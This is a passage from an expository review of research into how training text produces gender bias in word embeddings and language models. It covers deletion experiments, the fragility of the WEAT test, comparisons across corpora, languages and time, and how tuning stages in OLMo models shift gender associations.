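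Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found the same problem in economics, where removing less than 1% of the data could overturn several published results. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. They attribute this fragility to effects that are small compared with the variation in the data, and show that it can occur without extreme outliers, even in a large dataset with a correct model.

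Deleting 10,000 *Times* articles lowered the GloVe effect by 2.41, more than twice its original size of 1.14. The remaining 99.3% of the corpus produced a strong effect in the opposite direction, which also doesn't fit the idea of a neutral newspaper with a few biased articles. The original effect was the net result of many articles that partly cancelled each other out.

Articles differ enormously in influence. If all *Times* articles contributed equally, each would account for 0.00007% of the effect. Strand's obituary accounts for an estimated 0.38%, over 5,000 times as much. But the 25 articles that most increase the bias together account for only about 6% of the effect, so reversing it requires removing hundreds of articles.

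This inequality is partly due to the test itself. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". In the *Times*, "astronomy" is the rarest of the eight science words and "hers" the rarest of the eight female words. Some form of "astronomy" or "astronomer" appears in 13 of the 50 titles. Among the science and arts words, rarer ones also moved further when articles were removed, with an $r^2$ of 0.828 between the logarithm of a word's frequency and the change in its relative position.

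The vectors of rare words move further because a few articles can contain much of the evidence about them. Suppose "hers" occurs near "scientist" ten times in a corpus, five of them in one article. Deleting that article halves the count and lowers the logarithm of the count, which GloVe is trained to approximate, by 0.69. If "she" occurs near "scientist" 2,000 times, deleting five of those occurrences lowers the logarithm by only 0.0025.

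Antoniak and Mimno, in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), call words "bursty" if they are rare overall but frequent in a few documents. They repeatedly drew random samples of documents from court opinions, *Times* articles and Reddit posts, and trained new vectors on each sample. For one appeals court, no word was among the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in all seven samples they print. One list included "viability" and "abortion", and another "incarceration" and "visit".

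These samples are a much harsher test than Brunet and colleagues' random deletions because each leaves out about 37% of the documents and the corpora were far smaller. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the results of many such samples, especially for small corpora.

WEAT makes the problem worse by giving every word in a set the same weight. In the 2021 Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues counted 5,706 uses of "hers" and 3.72 million of "her". "Hers" makes up about one in 1,500 uses of the eight female words, but it gets an eighth of the weight in each word's average similarity to them. If the *Times* uses "hers" at the same rate, 20 years of articles contain only about 3,300 uses, and 1,000 well-chosen articles could contain a large share of them. This weakness is separate from those that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved.

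Still, "astronomy" could not have reversed the effect by itself. Suppose that the other 15 science and arts words keep their scores, with science still leaning male, while "astronomy" moves further and further towards the female side. This lowers the average for science, but it also increases the standard deviation, by which WEAT divides. If "astronomy" has a very large negative score $-x$ and we ignore the other scores, the effect size approaches

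$$d\approx\frac{-x/8}{x/4}=-0.5$$

The effect size could not have fallen below this limit unless other words had moved too, and it fell to −1.27. Those words must have been either several science and arts words or gendered words such as "hers", which affect the scores of all 16 science and arts words.

The reversal therefore has two causes. The *Times* contains many articles that link men with science, and removing enough of them changes the vectors. The test also depends on rare words, which is partly why removing so few articles is enough to reverse the result. The figure of 0.07% is therefore stronger evidence that this WEAT is fragile than that only a few articles make the newspaper biased.

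A better test would choose articles using one list of science and arts words and measure the result with another. If the effect still reversed, the deleted articles would matter for science in general, not only for the words on the first list. Brunet and colleagues checked a second measure of bias, the position of each word along a gender direction, and it changed as expected. But they used the same 32 words for this check and for their word2vec check, so neither shows whether the effect extends to other words.

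### Beyond one test and one kind of model

The Wikipedia percentages are less certain than the *Times* results. In *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, McGovern (2021) reduced the weight of biased articles instead of deleting them. Her Simple English Wikipedia corpus had exactly as many articles and words as Brunet and colleagues' corpus, and her settings were nearly identical to theirs. Yet before any correction, her average effect size for science and arts was 0.577, compared with their 0.957, and for instruments and weapons it was 1.04, compared with their 0.108.

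Both studies averaged ten training runs, so random starting values are very unlikely to explain such large differences. The cause is probably something in the software or in how the text was prepared. The two science and arts results differ by 0.38, which is as large as the drop Brunet and colleagues got by deleting ten chosen articles.

Deleting an article also cannot show which part of it matters. Removing Strand's obituary removes every "he" and "his" near "astronomy", but also the rest of its text. Separating their effects would require editing the article instead, for example by swapping its pronouns and leaving everything else unchanged.

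We also can't generalize from these results to other biases. Articles chosen for their effect on science and arts words may have little effect on "nurse" or "captain". In their conference slides, Brunet and colleagues propose future work that would study several biases at once, use measures with more words, and test applications built on the vectors. They also ask whether the results would hold for BERT.

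Researchers have since applied influence functions to much larger models. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), for instance, uses them to find training examples that make a language model's output toxic, and penalises those examples during training. But influence is harder to estimate in these models, because the shortcut that made estimating it manageable for GloVe is not available.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well influence functions work in small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical feature or fact, retrained the model, and selected the cases it no longer got right. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the original model, ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential.

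Success depended heavily on what the model had learned. Up to 86% of the top ten had the right feature for sentences like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives like "the boy hurt himself". Many of the others were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

For facts, the best result was 35%. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues did not study gender bias, but their results suggest that many of the sentences behind a biased association might not state it directly. The influential *Times* articles that contain none of the test's science or arts words are a simpler example.

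## Do other sources, periods and places give other biases, and do they mirror society?

Researchers can vary the training text by deleting articles, or they can compare corpora that already differ, such as news reports and medical papers. If text causes the bias, the same training method should produce different biases from texts that describe women and men differently. These comparisons are easy because programmers have published vectors for many corpora, but the corpora also differ in size, subject and vocabulary.

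### News, tweets and medical papers

Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, ran WEAT on vectors from four sources. These were Google News, 400 million tweets, the biomedical papers in the PubMed database, and GAP, a small collection of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect:

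| Association tested | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, 2-word window | PubMed, 30-word window | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career male, family female | 1.37* | 1.31* | −0.42 | 0.67 | 1.44* |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 1.02* | 0.65 | −1.40 | −1.20 | 1.04 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.25* | 0.74 | −0.98 | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Intelligence male, appearance female | 0.98* | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
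| Strength male, weakness female | 0.89* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72* | 0.77* |

In PubMed, the mathematics words lean much more female than the arts words, with a large effect size of −1.40. Chaloner and Maldonado conclude that PubMed has the least gender bias, but their test detects only associations in the stereotyped direction, so it counts a strong reversal as no bias. The reversal may have little to do with gender in medicine, because some of the test words have other uses in scientific papers. "Novel", from the arts list, is usually an adjective there, and "addition", from the mathematics list, mostly occurs in the phrase "in addition".

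The two PubMed columns come from the same text, but widening the window from two words to 30 moved the career and family effect from −0.42 to 0.67. That change is larger than any difference between Google News and Twitter. Anyone comparing vectors from two sources could therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference in the text.

The weaker effects on Twitter are also ambiguous. Tweets may be less stereotyped than news, or the vectors may be noisier, since Chaloner and Maldonado suggest that hashtags and spellings like "alwaaaaays" split the evidence about a word among many variants.

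GAP has no imbalance in pronouns, yet its career and family effect is as strong as in Google News. We would expect this if association matters more than frequency imbalance, since equalising the pronouns does not change how the sentences describe women and men. The other GAP results are much less reliable because the corpus has a vocabulary of only 7,400 words and lacks six of the eight mathematics words and 21 of the 25 intelligence words. It lacks only one word from each of the career and family lists. Chaloner and Maldonado also trained the GAP vectors with fastText, whereas the others came from word2vec.

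### One model, ten datasets

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora* (2020), Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues at Clarkson University took a BERT model already trained on Wikipedia and books, and trained a separate copy further on each of ten datasets. They then measured the average absolute cosine between 320 occupation words and the gender direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for Google News.

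The original model scored 0.051. Training on RtGender, a collection of replies to online posts by men and women, raised the score to 0.127, but training on toxic comments raised it only to 0.063. The researchers read the toxic comments and found that most were about race or sexuality. Sentences from linguistics books, which sound harmless, raised the score to 0.096. The researchers conclude that a dataset's description is a poor guide to its effect on gender bias, and that developers should measure that effect.

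However, each dataset had its own task. For RtGender, the model had to predict the gender of a post's author from the replies, which rewards it for separating the genders. Another dataset had only 636 lines, and the model got 52% of its yes-or-no questions right, barely better than chance. The model's bias score still rose by almost half, to 0.075. Further training can evidently raise the score even when the model learns almost nothing useful from the text, so we can't treat the ten scores as measurements of bias in the ten texts.

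### Nine languages of Wikipedia

The Clarkson group also trained word2vec on Wikipedia in nine languages for *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages* (Chen, Mahoney and colleagues, 2021). They had to shorten the list of occupations to 32 and replace several gendered pairs, because some languages use the same word for "he" and "she". In English, "nurse" leaned most strongly female (0.32) and "engineer" most strongly male (−0.26).

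Comparing languages by their average bias proved difficult. German has two words for "scientist", a masculine form that scores −0.06 and a feminine form that scores 0.32. Their simple average is 0.13, which leans female. But the masculine form is 24 times as common, and weighting by frequency gives −0.04, which leans slightly male. Much of the score comes from German grammar with either average. Chen and colleagues prefer the weighted one, partly because it makes the languages look more alike.

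Other problems affect particular editions. The Wolof Wikipedia had 1,422 articles, compared with 6.2 million in English, and contained only two of the occupation words. In Chinese, the gendered pairs did not produce one clearly dominant direction, and "father" and "son" were scored as female.

"Husband" leaned female in all eight languages where it occurred, although its meaning should make it lean male. Chen and colleagues point out that writers often use it in phrases like "her husband". This fits the earlier finding that the word is far more common in women's biographies, and it suggests that a word's vector reflects the words that appear near it, even when these conflict with its meaning.

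*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language ...* (Napp, 2023) covered many more languages. It used fastText vectors trained on 82 editions of Wikipedia and on text in 75 languages from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Napp combined three stereotypes into one score and found a correlation of 0.59 between languages' Wikipedia scores and their web scores. For the science stereotype alone, the correlation was 0.42. So two bodies of text in one language can give noticeably different biases even with the same algorithm, although errors in translating the word lists and training on small corpora would also lower the correlation.

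### Wikipedia from 2006 to 2020

Comparing versions of one source avoids many of these difficulties. Schmahl, Tax and colleagues, in *Is Wikipedia succeeding in reducing gender bias?*, trained word2vec with the same settings on 11 copies of the English Wikipedia saved between 2006 and 2020. For each list of words, they subtracted the average cosine with female words from the average cosine with male words, so positive values are male:

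| | 2008 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Family | −0.055 | −0.050 | −0.037 |
| Science | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.019 |
| Arts | −0.044 | −0.046 | −0.058 |

The career and family words became more neutral. *Stereotypical Gender Associations* (Jones et al.) had found the same trend in English books published between 1800 and 2000. The science words shifted from a male bias to a female one, even though only about 12% of Wikipedia's biographies of scientists were about women. Schmahl and colleagues suggest that this is because editors state a woman's gender more often than a man's. A phrase like "female scientist" puts a female word beside a science word, while calling a man just a "scientist" doesn't put a male word there.

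WEAT would not have detected this change. The averages and spreads that Schmahl and colleagues publish give an estimated effect size for science and arts of about 1.5 in both 2008 and 2020. The science and arts words both moved towards the female side, and the gap between them shrank by about the same proportion as the spread.

Schmahl and colleagues tracked 1,000 random sets of eight words to check whether the whole vocabulary was shifting. On average, the sets barely moved. The changes for science and career stood out clearly, while the evidence for arts and family was weaker. A fall in the ratio of "he" to "she" might also push common words towards the female side, but it can't explain all the changes, because the family words moved the other way.

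Wikipedia also grew and began covering new subjects over these years. Articles added in the previous two years showed similar but noisier trends, so it is unclear how much of the change came from new articles rather than from rewriting old ones.

### Do the vectors follow the job market?

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women and the share of women in each occupation. Later studies found weaker correlations. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the Google News vectors with American employment in 2015 and found an $r^2$ of 0.46, equivalent to a correlation of 0.68. Occupations with equal numbers of women and men had almost no gender bias in the vectors.

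They also compared census data with vectors trained separately on American English from each decade between 1910 and 1990. Bias and employment were significantly correlated in every decade. A bias score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female, whichever decade the text came from. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average occupation moved closer to neutral as women's share of the jobs rose.

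The trend over time is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two things that rise over the same few decades will correlate. The correlations within each decade avoid this problem because they compare occupations at a single time.

Garg and colleagues then tested whether gender bias in the Google News vectors followed employment or stereotypes, using crowdworkers' stereotype ratings collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues. For the same occupations, the bias had an $r^2$ of 0.66 with the ratings and 0.41 with employment. When a regression included both, only the ratings remained significant. Where the vectors associated an occupation with women more than its workforce would suggest, the crowdworkers usually did too.

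This suggests that the text contains stereotypes as well as facts about who does which job. But the ratings may also fit the words better, because crowdworkers judged the same words that the vectors represent, whereas the census counts people in official categories that may match a word only roughly. In a regression with two related measures, the less precise one can lose its significance even if it has a real effect.

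Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, made a similar comparison for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom. They used GloVe vectors trained on 2014 Wikipedia and an archive of newswire reports, and found a correlation of 0.57 between the vectors' gender associations and the proportions of men and women in each job, though the paper later gives the figure as 53%. A correlation of 0.57 means that employment accounts for about a third of the variation in those associations.

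Their list of the most male occupations includes "secretary", although most British secretaries are women. This is probably because a secretary in the news is usually a secretary of state or the general secretary of an organisation. The vectors may describe these secretaries correctly, but the employment figures cover different people.

### American states and 99 countries

If vectors reflect the society that produced the text, they should also differ from place to place. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained separate word2vec vectors on English tweets from 2018 for 99 countries and 51 American regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). They measured how far themed lists of words leaned male or female in each place, and compared the results with statistics on women's pay, education, health and political power.

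Across the countries, words about government leaned more female where women had more political power, with an $R^2$ of 0.28. Lists of random words never gave an $R^2$ above 0.09 for any statistic. The strongest result for the American regions was for words like "dangerous" and "toxic", which leaned more female in states where women earned less relative to men, with an $R^2$ of 0.51. Friedman and colleagues say this is consistent with men asserting dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened, but they did not test that explanation.

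Caution is warranted because the table for countries alone has 162 combinations of themed lists and statistics, and some will look strong by chance. The researchers also had a program drop words from each list to improve the fit in a fifth of the countries, then included those same countries when they measured the final fit. The choice of algorithm also mattered. In a separate comparison on the same American tweets, the result for threatening words and pay was 0.61 with skip-gram and 0.30 with GloVe.

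Friedman and colleagues used from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius up to 10 million, their maximum for any one place. Van Loon and colleagues later showed that differences in word frequency could produce misleading correlations between regional tweets and racial attitudes. Friedman and colleagues report simple correlations without controls for frequency, income or education, so their results could be misleading for the same reason.

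Napp's findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that these biases simply mirror society. Stereotypes about careers, mathematics and science were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. They were also stronger where women and men were more equal on an index of education, work, politics and health, although this relationship mostly disappeared after controlling for wealth or individualism. Women's participation in the labour force had no consistent relationship with the stereotypes.

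Napp suggests that people in rich countries may see women's and men's different careers as free choices that reveal their nature, which would reinforce stereotypes even as formal equality increases. A more mundane explanation is that poorer countries tend to have smaller corpora and worse translations of the word lists, and the resulting noise pulls the measured associations towards zero. The results held when Napp looked only at OECD members, which are mostly rich, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

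### Who writes, and about what

Text can differ from reality because of reporting bias, writers' tendency to mention some things more often than they occur. For example, news reports mention ministers far more often than typists. Even a perfect summary of such text would give a poor estimate of who does which job.

Some groups also write much more than others. Schmahl and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which fewer than 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women, and Chaloner and Maldonado cite a report from the same year in which women made up a third of full-time journalists. Wikipedia's size also varies by language. In 2020, it had 29 articles per 1,000 native French speakers and 1.2 per 1,000 native Chinese speakers. The Chinese government blocks the site, so the Chinese edition mostly reflects writers outside the mainland.

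Petreski and Hashim (2022), in *Word embeddings are biased. But whose bias are they reflecting?*, tested whether the Google News vectors are closer to men's associations than to women's. They used a word association game in which people see a word and reply with the first three words that come to mind. For 37,645 players aged roughly 24 to 47, they measured the average cosine distance between the prompts and the replies. The distance was smaller for men (0.2588) than for women (0.2620). The difference was statistically significant, and they interpret it as a male-centred worldview in the vectors.

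The difference is tiny, about 6% of the standard deviation among players. If one picked a man and a woman at random, the man's replies would be closer to the vectors about 52% of the time. Petreski and Hashim did not control for education or native language, and they call the study preliminary. Cosines also depend on word frequency, so men's replies could be closer just because men chose more common or rarer words than women did. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that men wrote most of the newspaper archive.

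### From correlation to cause

The correlations with employment support the claim that bias comes from the text. The training program has no access to a census, so if its vectors match job statistics, that information must have come from the text. But we can't tell from a correlation of 0.57 or 0.68 whether the text describes the workforce accurately or exaggerates its divisions.

Comparisons between corpora are weaker evidence about cause, because the corpora differ in much besides their gender content. Neither Chaloner and Maldonado nor Schmahl and colleagues counted how often science words appeared near male and female words in each text; they measured only the vectors. A better study would take equal-sized samples from each corpus, train on each several times with the same settings, and check whether the vectors differ most where the counts differ most.

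Brunet and colleagues' deletions are better evidence of cause than the comparisons are, but they used only one newspaper and one small encyclopedia. The comparisons cover a much wider range of text. The link between men and careers and between women and families appears in news, tweets, Wikipedia and two centuries of books, so it would be hard to attribute to the quirks of a single corpus.

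## Does the training text also explain bias in contextual embeddings and large language models?

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from static embeddings. In a contextual model, the vector for "nurse" can also depend on whether the nurse in a particular sentence is a woman or a man. Large language models use contextual embeddings and are trained in stages. Developers first train them to predict words in an enormous corpus (pretraining), then tune them on much smaller collections of example answers, and often on pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. The text used at any of these stages could introduce or change a bias.

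### Male and female contexts in ELMo

ELMo's developers trained it on the One Billion Word news corpus, in which male pronouns outnumber female ones by about 3.3 to one. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well its vectors for occupation words reflect the gender of the person in the sentence. For example, a good contextual model's vector for "engineer" in "the engineer went back to her home" should reflect that the engineer is a woman.

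They collected sentences in which an occupation word and a gendered word referred to the same person, and made a copy of each with the genders swapped. They then trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from the vector for the occupation word alone. It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women.

The test set had only 62 sentences before swapping, and the percentages fit 59 and 50 correct answers out of 62. The 14.5-point gap is probably not due to chance, but its true size could be from about 3 to 26 points.

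Zhao and colleagues conclude that ELMo represents male gender more accurately than female gender. The result can also be read as the classifier leaning towards "male", which it would have guessed for 71 of the 124 sentences. The swapping gave the classifier equal numbers of men and women to learn from, so this lean probably comes from ELMo's vectors. Zhao and colleagues did not retrain ELMo on more balanced text, so the link between the lean and the surplus of male pronouns is an inference.

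They also looked for the main directions in which the vectors for occupation words changed when they swapped the genders. They found two in ELMo, whereas GloVe's static vectors have one gender direction. One separated male from female contexts, and the other separated words like "lawyer" and "developer" from words like "cashier" and "nurse", whichever pronoun the sentence contained. ELMo therefore seems to combine the gender in the sentence with a gender association that belongs to the word itself, much like the one in a static vector. This affects applications too, since a program that used ELMo to work out whom a pronoun refers to did much better when the answer fitted a stereotype.

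### When the sentence contradicts the stereotype

In a Dutch version of BERT, a job title's own gender association almost completely outweighed the sentence around it. For *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained the model from scratch on 26 million words of Dutch books. They learned a gender direction from pairs of gendered words, then measured which side of it a job title fell on in short sentences like "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). The title fell on the matching side 82.5% of the time when the subject's gender fitted the stereotype for the job, and 43.7% of the time when it did not.

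Many Dutch jobs have a female title with its own ending, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse, and an unmarked title, "verpleger", which can refer to a man or to anyone. Rearranging the results for unmarked titles shows how little the subject mattered. These are the percentages of titles that fell on the female side:

| Job | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men | 7% | 9% |
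| Mostly done by women | 60% | 60% |

Changing "man" to "woman" made almost no difference, but changing the job title did. When the title had a female ending and the subject was female, 83% of the titles for male-dominated jobs fell on the female side.

The text may explain this bias if Dutch writers often use the female title for women, because the unmarked title would then occur mostly in sentences about men. However, Klein and colleagues could not check this, because they took the stereotypes from Dutch employment statistics and did not count how the books used each title.

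The model may also have encoded the subject's gender in a direction they did not test. They learned their direction from words like "man" and "woman", while Zhao and colleagues trained their classifier on occupation words in male and female contexts. If the Dutch model has two gender directions, as ELMo does, a test along one could miss the other. The corpus was also tiny by current standards, and a model trained on more text might make better use of the subject.

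Languages in which every noun has a gender complicate such tests further. In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and takes feminine articles and adjectives. Xiao and Li (2026) warn in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* that contextual models mix this grammatical gender with social associations, so a measure of one can easily pick up the other.

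### BERT on Wikipedia and on web text

Training the same model on different corpora tests the influence of text more directly. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT on English Wikipedia, on a large collection of web pages called CC-100, and on both. They did this for four model sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), producing 12 models.

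To measure gender bias, they gave each model sentences like "___ is a nurse" and recorded the probabilities of "she" and "he". They divided these by the probabilities of the same pronouns when the job was hidden too:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{she}\mid\text{job shown})}{p(\text{she}\mid\text{job hidden})}-\log\frac{p(\text{he}\mid\text{job shown})}{p(\text{he}\mid\text{job hidden})}$$

Suppose that showing "nurse" raises the probability of "she" from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers that of "he" from 0.50 to 0.40. The score is log 3 minus log 0.8, or 1.32, even though "he" is still more probable. Like PMI, the measure corrects for how common each pronoun is, so it captures association rather than frequency imbalance.

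Across 28 occupations, the gap between the pronouns grew slightly with model size in models trained on Wikipedia and seemed to shrink in models trained on web text. Models trained on both showed no consistent trend.

A second test gave a different ranking of the corpora. Ali and colleagues had the models complete sentences about some 50 groups, including Muslim, deaf and elderly people, and used another program to rate how negative the completions were. The models trained on web text were the most negative on average, with words like "stupid" and "insane" among their most likely completions. Those trained on Wikipedia were the least negative, and those trained on both corpora were in between. Larger models were generally more negative.

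The training text explains this second result well. For almost every group, sentences that mention it were more negative in CC-100 than in Wikipedia. The models rank in the same order as their corpora, and mixing the corpora gave a result in between.

For gender, the match between text and models is much less clear. Ali and colleagues compared how often each occupation occurred with male and female pronouns in the two corpora. The table shows the corpus in which each combination was relatively more common, if the difference was statistically significant:

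| Occupation | With male pronouns | With female pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| professor | Wikipedia | no clear difference |
| teacher | Wikipedia | web text |
| nurse | no clear difference | web text |
| model | no clear difference | Wikipedia |

The results for "professor" and "model" fit the idea that Wikipedia is the more stereotyped source, but the result for "nurse" is the opposite of what we would then expect. Most other occupations showed no significant difference.

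The comparison also depends on how often each whole pair appears, so Wikipedia's large surplus of "he" could make many male pairs more common there even if the associations were identical. The test of the models removes that kind of surplus. Each corpus was the same for all four model sizes, so its contents alone cannot explain why the gender gap rose with size in one case and fell in the other.

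Ali and colleagues trained every model for only 8,000 steps and describe their procedure as "quite rudimentary". Large and small models may be at different stages of learning after the same number of steps, so incomplete training could explain part of the apparent effect of model size.

Ali and colleagues then trained the models further to recognise toxic comments. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, whichever corpus they had started from. But all the models still wrongly flagged sentences that mentioned "gay", "queer" or "homosexual" unusually often. The researchers attribute this to the toxic comments used in the further training, in which such words are probably overrepresented. If so, the bias still comes from training text, but from these comments rather than the text that shaped the original vectors.

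### Word counts and stereotypes in larger models

Commercial developers rarely publish the text they train their models on. Studies that compare a large model with its training text therefore rely on open models, especially the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and counted how often a model assigned the stereotyped version a higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50%.

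In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, most of the preference for stereotypes developed in the first 7% of pretraining, at about the same time as basic language skills. The overall stereotype score then stayed fairly stable, including during tuning.

They also calculated PMI from a sample of each model's own training text. For each pair of sentences, they took the PMI of the stereotyped combination, such as "Italy" and "lazy", and subtracted the PMI of the alternative. The models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly where this difference was larger, after controls for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training, was significant on both sets of sentences by step 2,000, and persisted through tuning.

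This extends the link between PMI and bias from static vectors to large language models, although the test measured sentence probabilities rather than vector positions. The link is still a correlation, since writers who often put "Italy" near "lazy" probably express the same idea in many other ways, and the model could learn from any of them.

Changing the corpus had modest effects on the overall scores. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different selections of text. On one set of sentences, a model trained on the corpus Dolma preferred the stereotype 61.0% of the time, and one trained on another web corpus, DCLM, did so 61.9% of the time. A model trained on a mixture with three-quarters DCLM scored 63.5%, higher than either. Differences like these may be mostly chance. When ten copies of another model were trained on the same text from different random starting points, their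 scores on the same sentences had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

One change to the text, leaving Reddit posts out of Dolma, moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentences. But the 25 selections weren't meant to change how the text describes women and men, so their similar scores may only mean that most large collections of web text contain similar stereotypes.

### From Dolma to OLMo

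Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared Dolma directly with text from an earlier OLMo model with seven billion parameters. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

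They then had three versions of the model write about each occupation, using prompts like "On a typical day, the carpenter ...". The first version had only been pretrained. The second had also been trained on example answers, a step called instruction tuning. The third had gone through both steps and then been trained on preferences between answers. The three versions produced over three million responses in total.

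For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues measured how far women's share was from one half. An occupation with 25% women scores 0.25, and so does one with 75%. They also compared women's share with its value in Dolma:

| | Average deviation from an even split | Average change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
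| After preference training | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model largely followed the text, and its shares for individual occupations correlated strongly with those in Dolma. But it exaggerated the text's male lean, similar to the amplification Ethayarajh and colleagues found in static vectors.

Part of this amplification could come from the counting method. Thaler and colleagues counted only responses whose gendered words were all male or all female. Suppose each response had two gendered words, each with an independent 30% chance of being female. Then 9% of the responses would be all female and 49% all male, so women's share of the counted responses would be 16%. In practice, the words in a response usually refer to the same person, so the distortion should be much smaller.

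Dolma and the final model both score 0.25, but the equal scores are misleading on their own. Dolma deviates from an even split mainly because it contains too few women, while the final model wrote about women more often than men in most occupations.

Even so, the occupations kept much of their stereotyped order. Tuning raised women's share almost everywhere, but least in the jobs that people most associate with men. After preference training, women's share in the sciences was 52 points higher than in Dolma, and in architecture and engineering it was 51 points higher. The difference was only 10 points in construction and seven in installation and repair.

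### Why did tuning add women?

The gender balance of the tuning text does not fully explain the increase. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. This is more balanced than Dolma, so training on these answers could move a model closer to an even split, but it does not obviously explain why a model would go past one.

Preference training could shift a model towards women even when the answers it trains on are mostly male. It teaches the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so the difference between the two sets matters more than the gender balance in either. Thaler and colleagues found a male surplus of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so moving away from the rejected answers could mean moving towards women. They suggest this explanation but did not test it by changing the answers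 and training again.

The base model also had to continue an unfinished sentence, while the tuned models received instructions such as "Describe a specific person who is a carpenter". Some of the increase may come from this difference in prompts and not from tuning.

A study of a newer model, OLMo 3, has the same difficulty. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times as high after preference training, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. If the worker in an occupation was a woman in 30% of the base model's stories, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that to 57%.

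Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady increase at every stage, but the margins of error for the three tuned versions overlap widely. The clearest change is between the base model and the first tuned version, and the prompt also changed between those two.

They also checked the text used for instruction tuning. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones overall, but most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither finding explains such a large increase in women.

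Stereotypes persisted here as well. The odds that a character was female were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. Unlike the earlier OLMo, the base version of OLMo 3 already made nearly all occupations more female than they are in the American workforce. The two models had different training text and different prompts, and either could explain this difference.

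Both studies measured what models write. An experiment by Yahia and colleagues suggests that a model could write about more women while its internal vectors hardly changed. In three small models, the researchers added random noise to the vectors for the word that triggers a stereotype, such as "Italy", to disrupt the model's preference. They then restored one internal vector at a time and measured how much of the preference returned.

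In the tuned models, a vector from the same model before tuning restored the preference about as well as the tuned model's own vector. The tests included gender stereotypes. Tuning changed the strength of the preferences somewhat, but in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. Tuning therefore seems to leave in place most of what pretraining put into these models' vectors.

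### Does a model copy each word's gender from the text?

Speech translation is a different test, because a model can use the speaker's voice as well as what it learned from text. The English sentence "I have become a student" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but Italian requires "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. They counted the masculine and feminine forms of such words in the training text. On average, about 70% were masculine.

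A model that copied its training text word by word would always choose the more common form of a word. Conti and colleagues' main model often chose the less common form. When it produced a feminine word, the masculine form was more common in 88% of cases in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian.

These percentages are high partly because few of the words have a feminine form that is more common in the text, so it is more informative to compare those words with the others. Across the three languages combined, the model chose the feminine for 53% of the words whose feminine form is more common and for 42% of those whose masculine form is more common, so its choices for individual words did follow the text, but only slightly.

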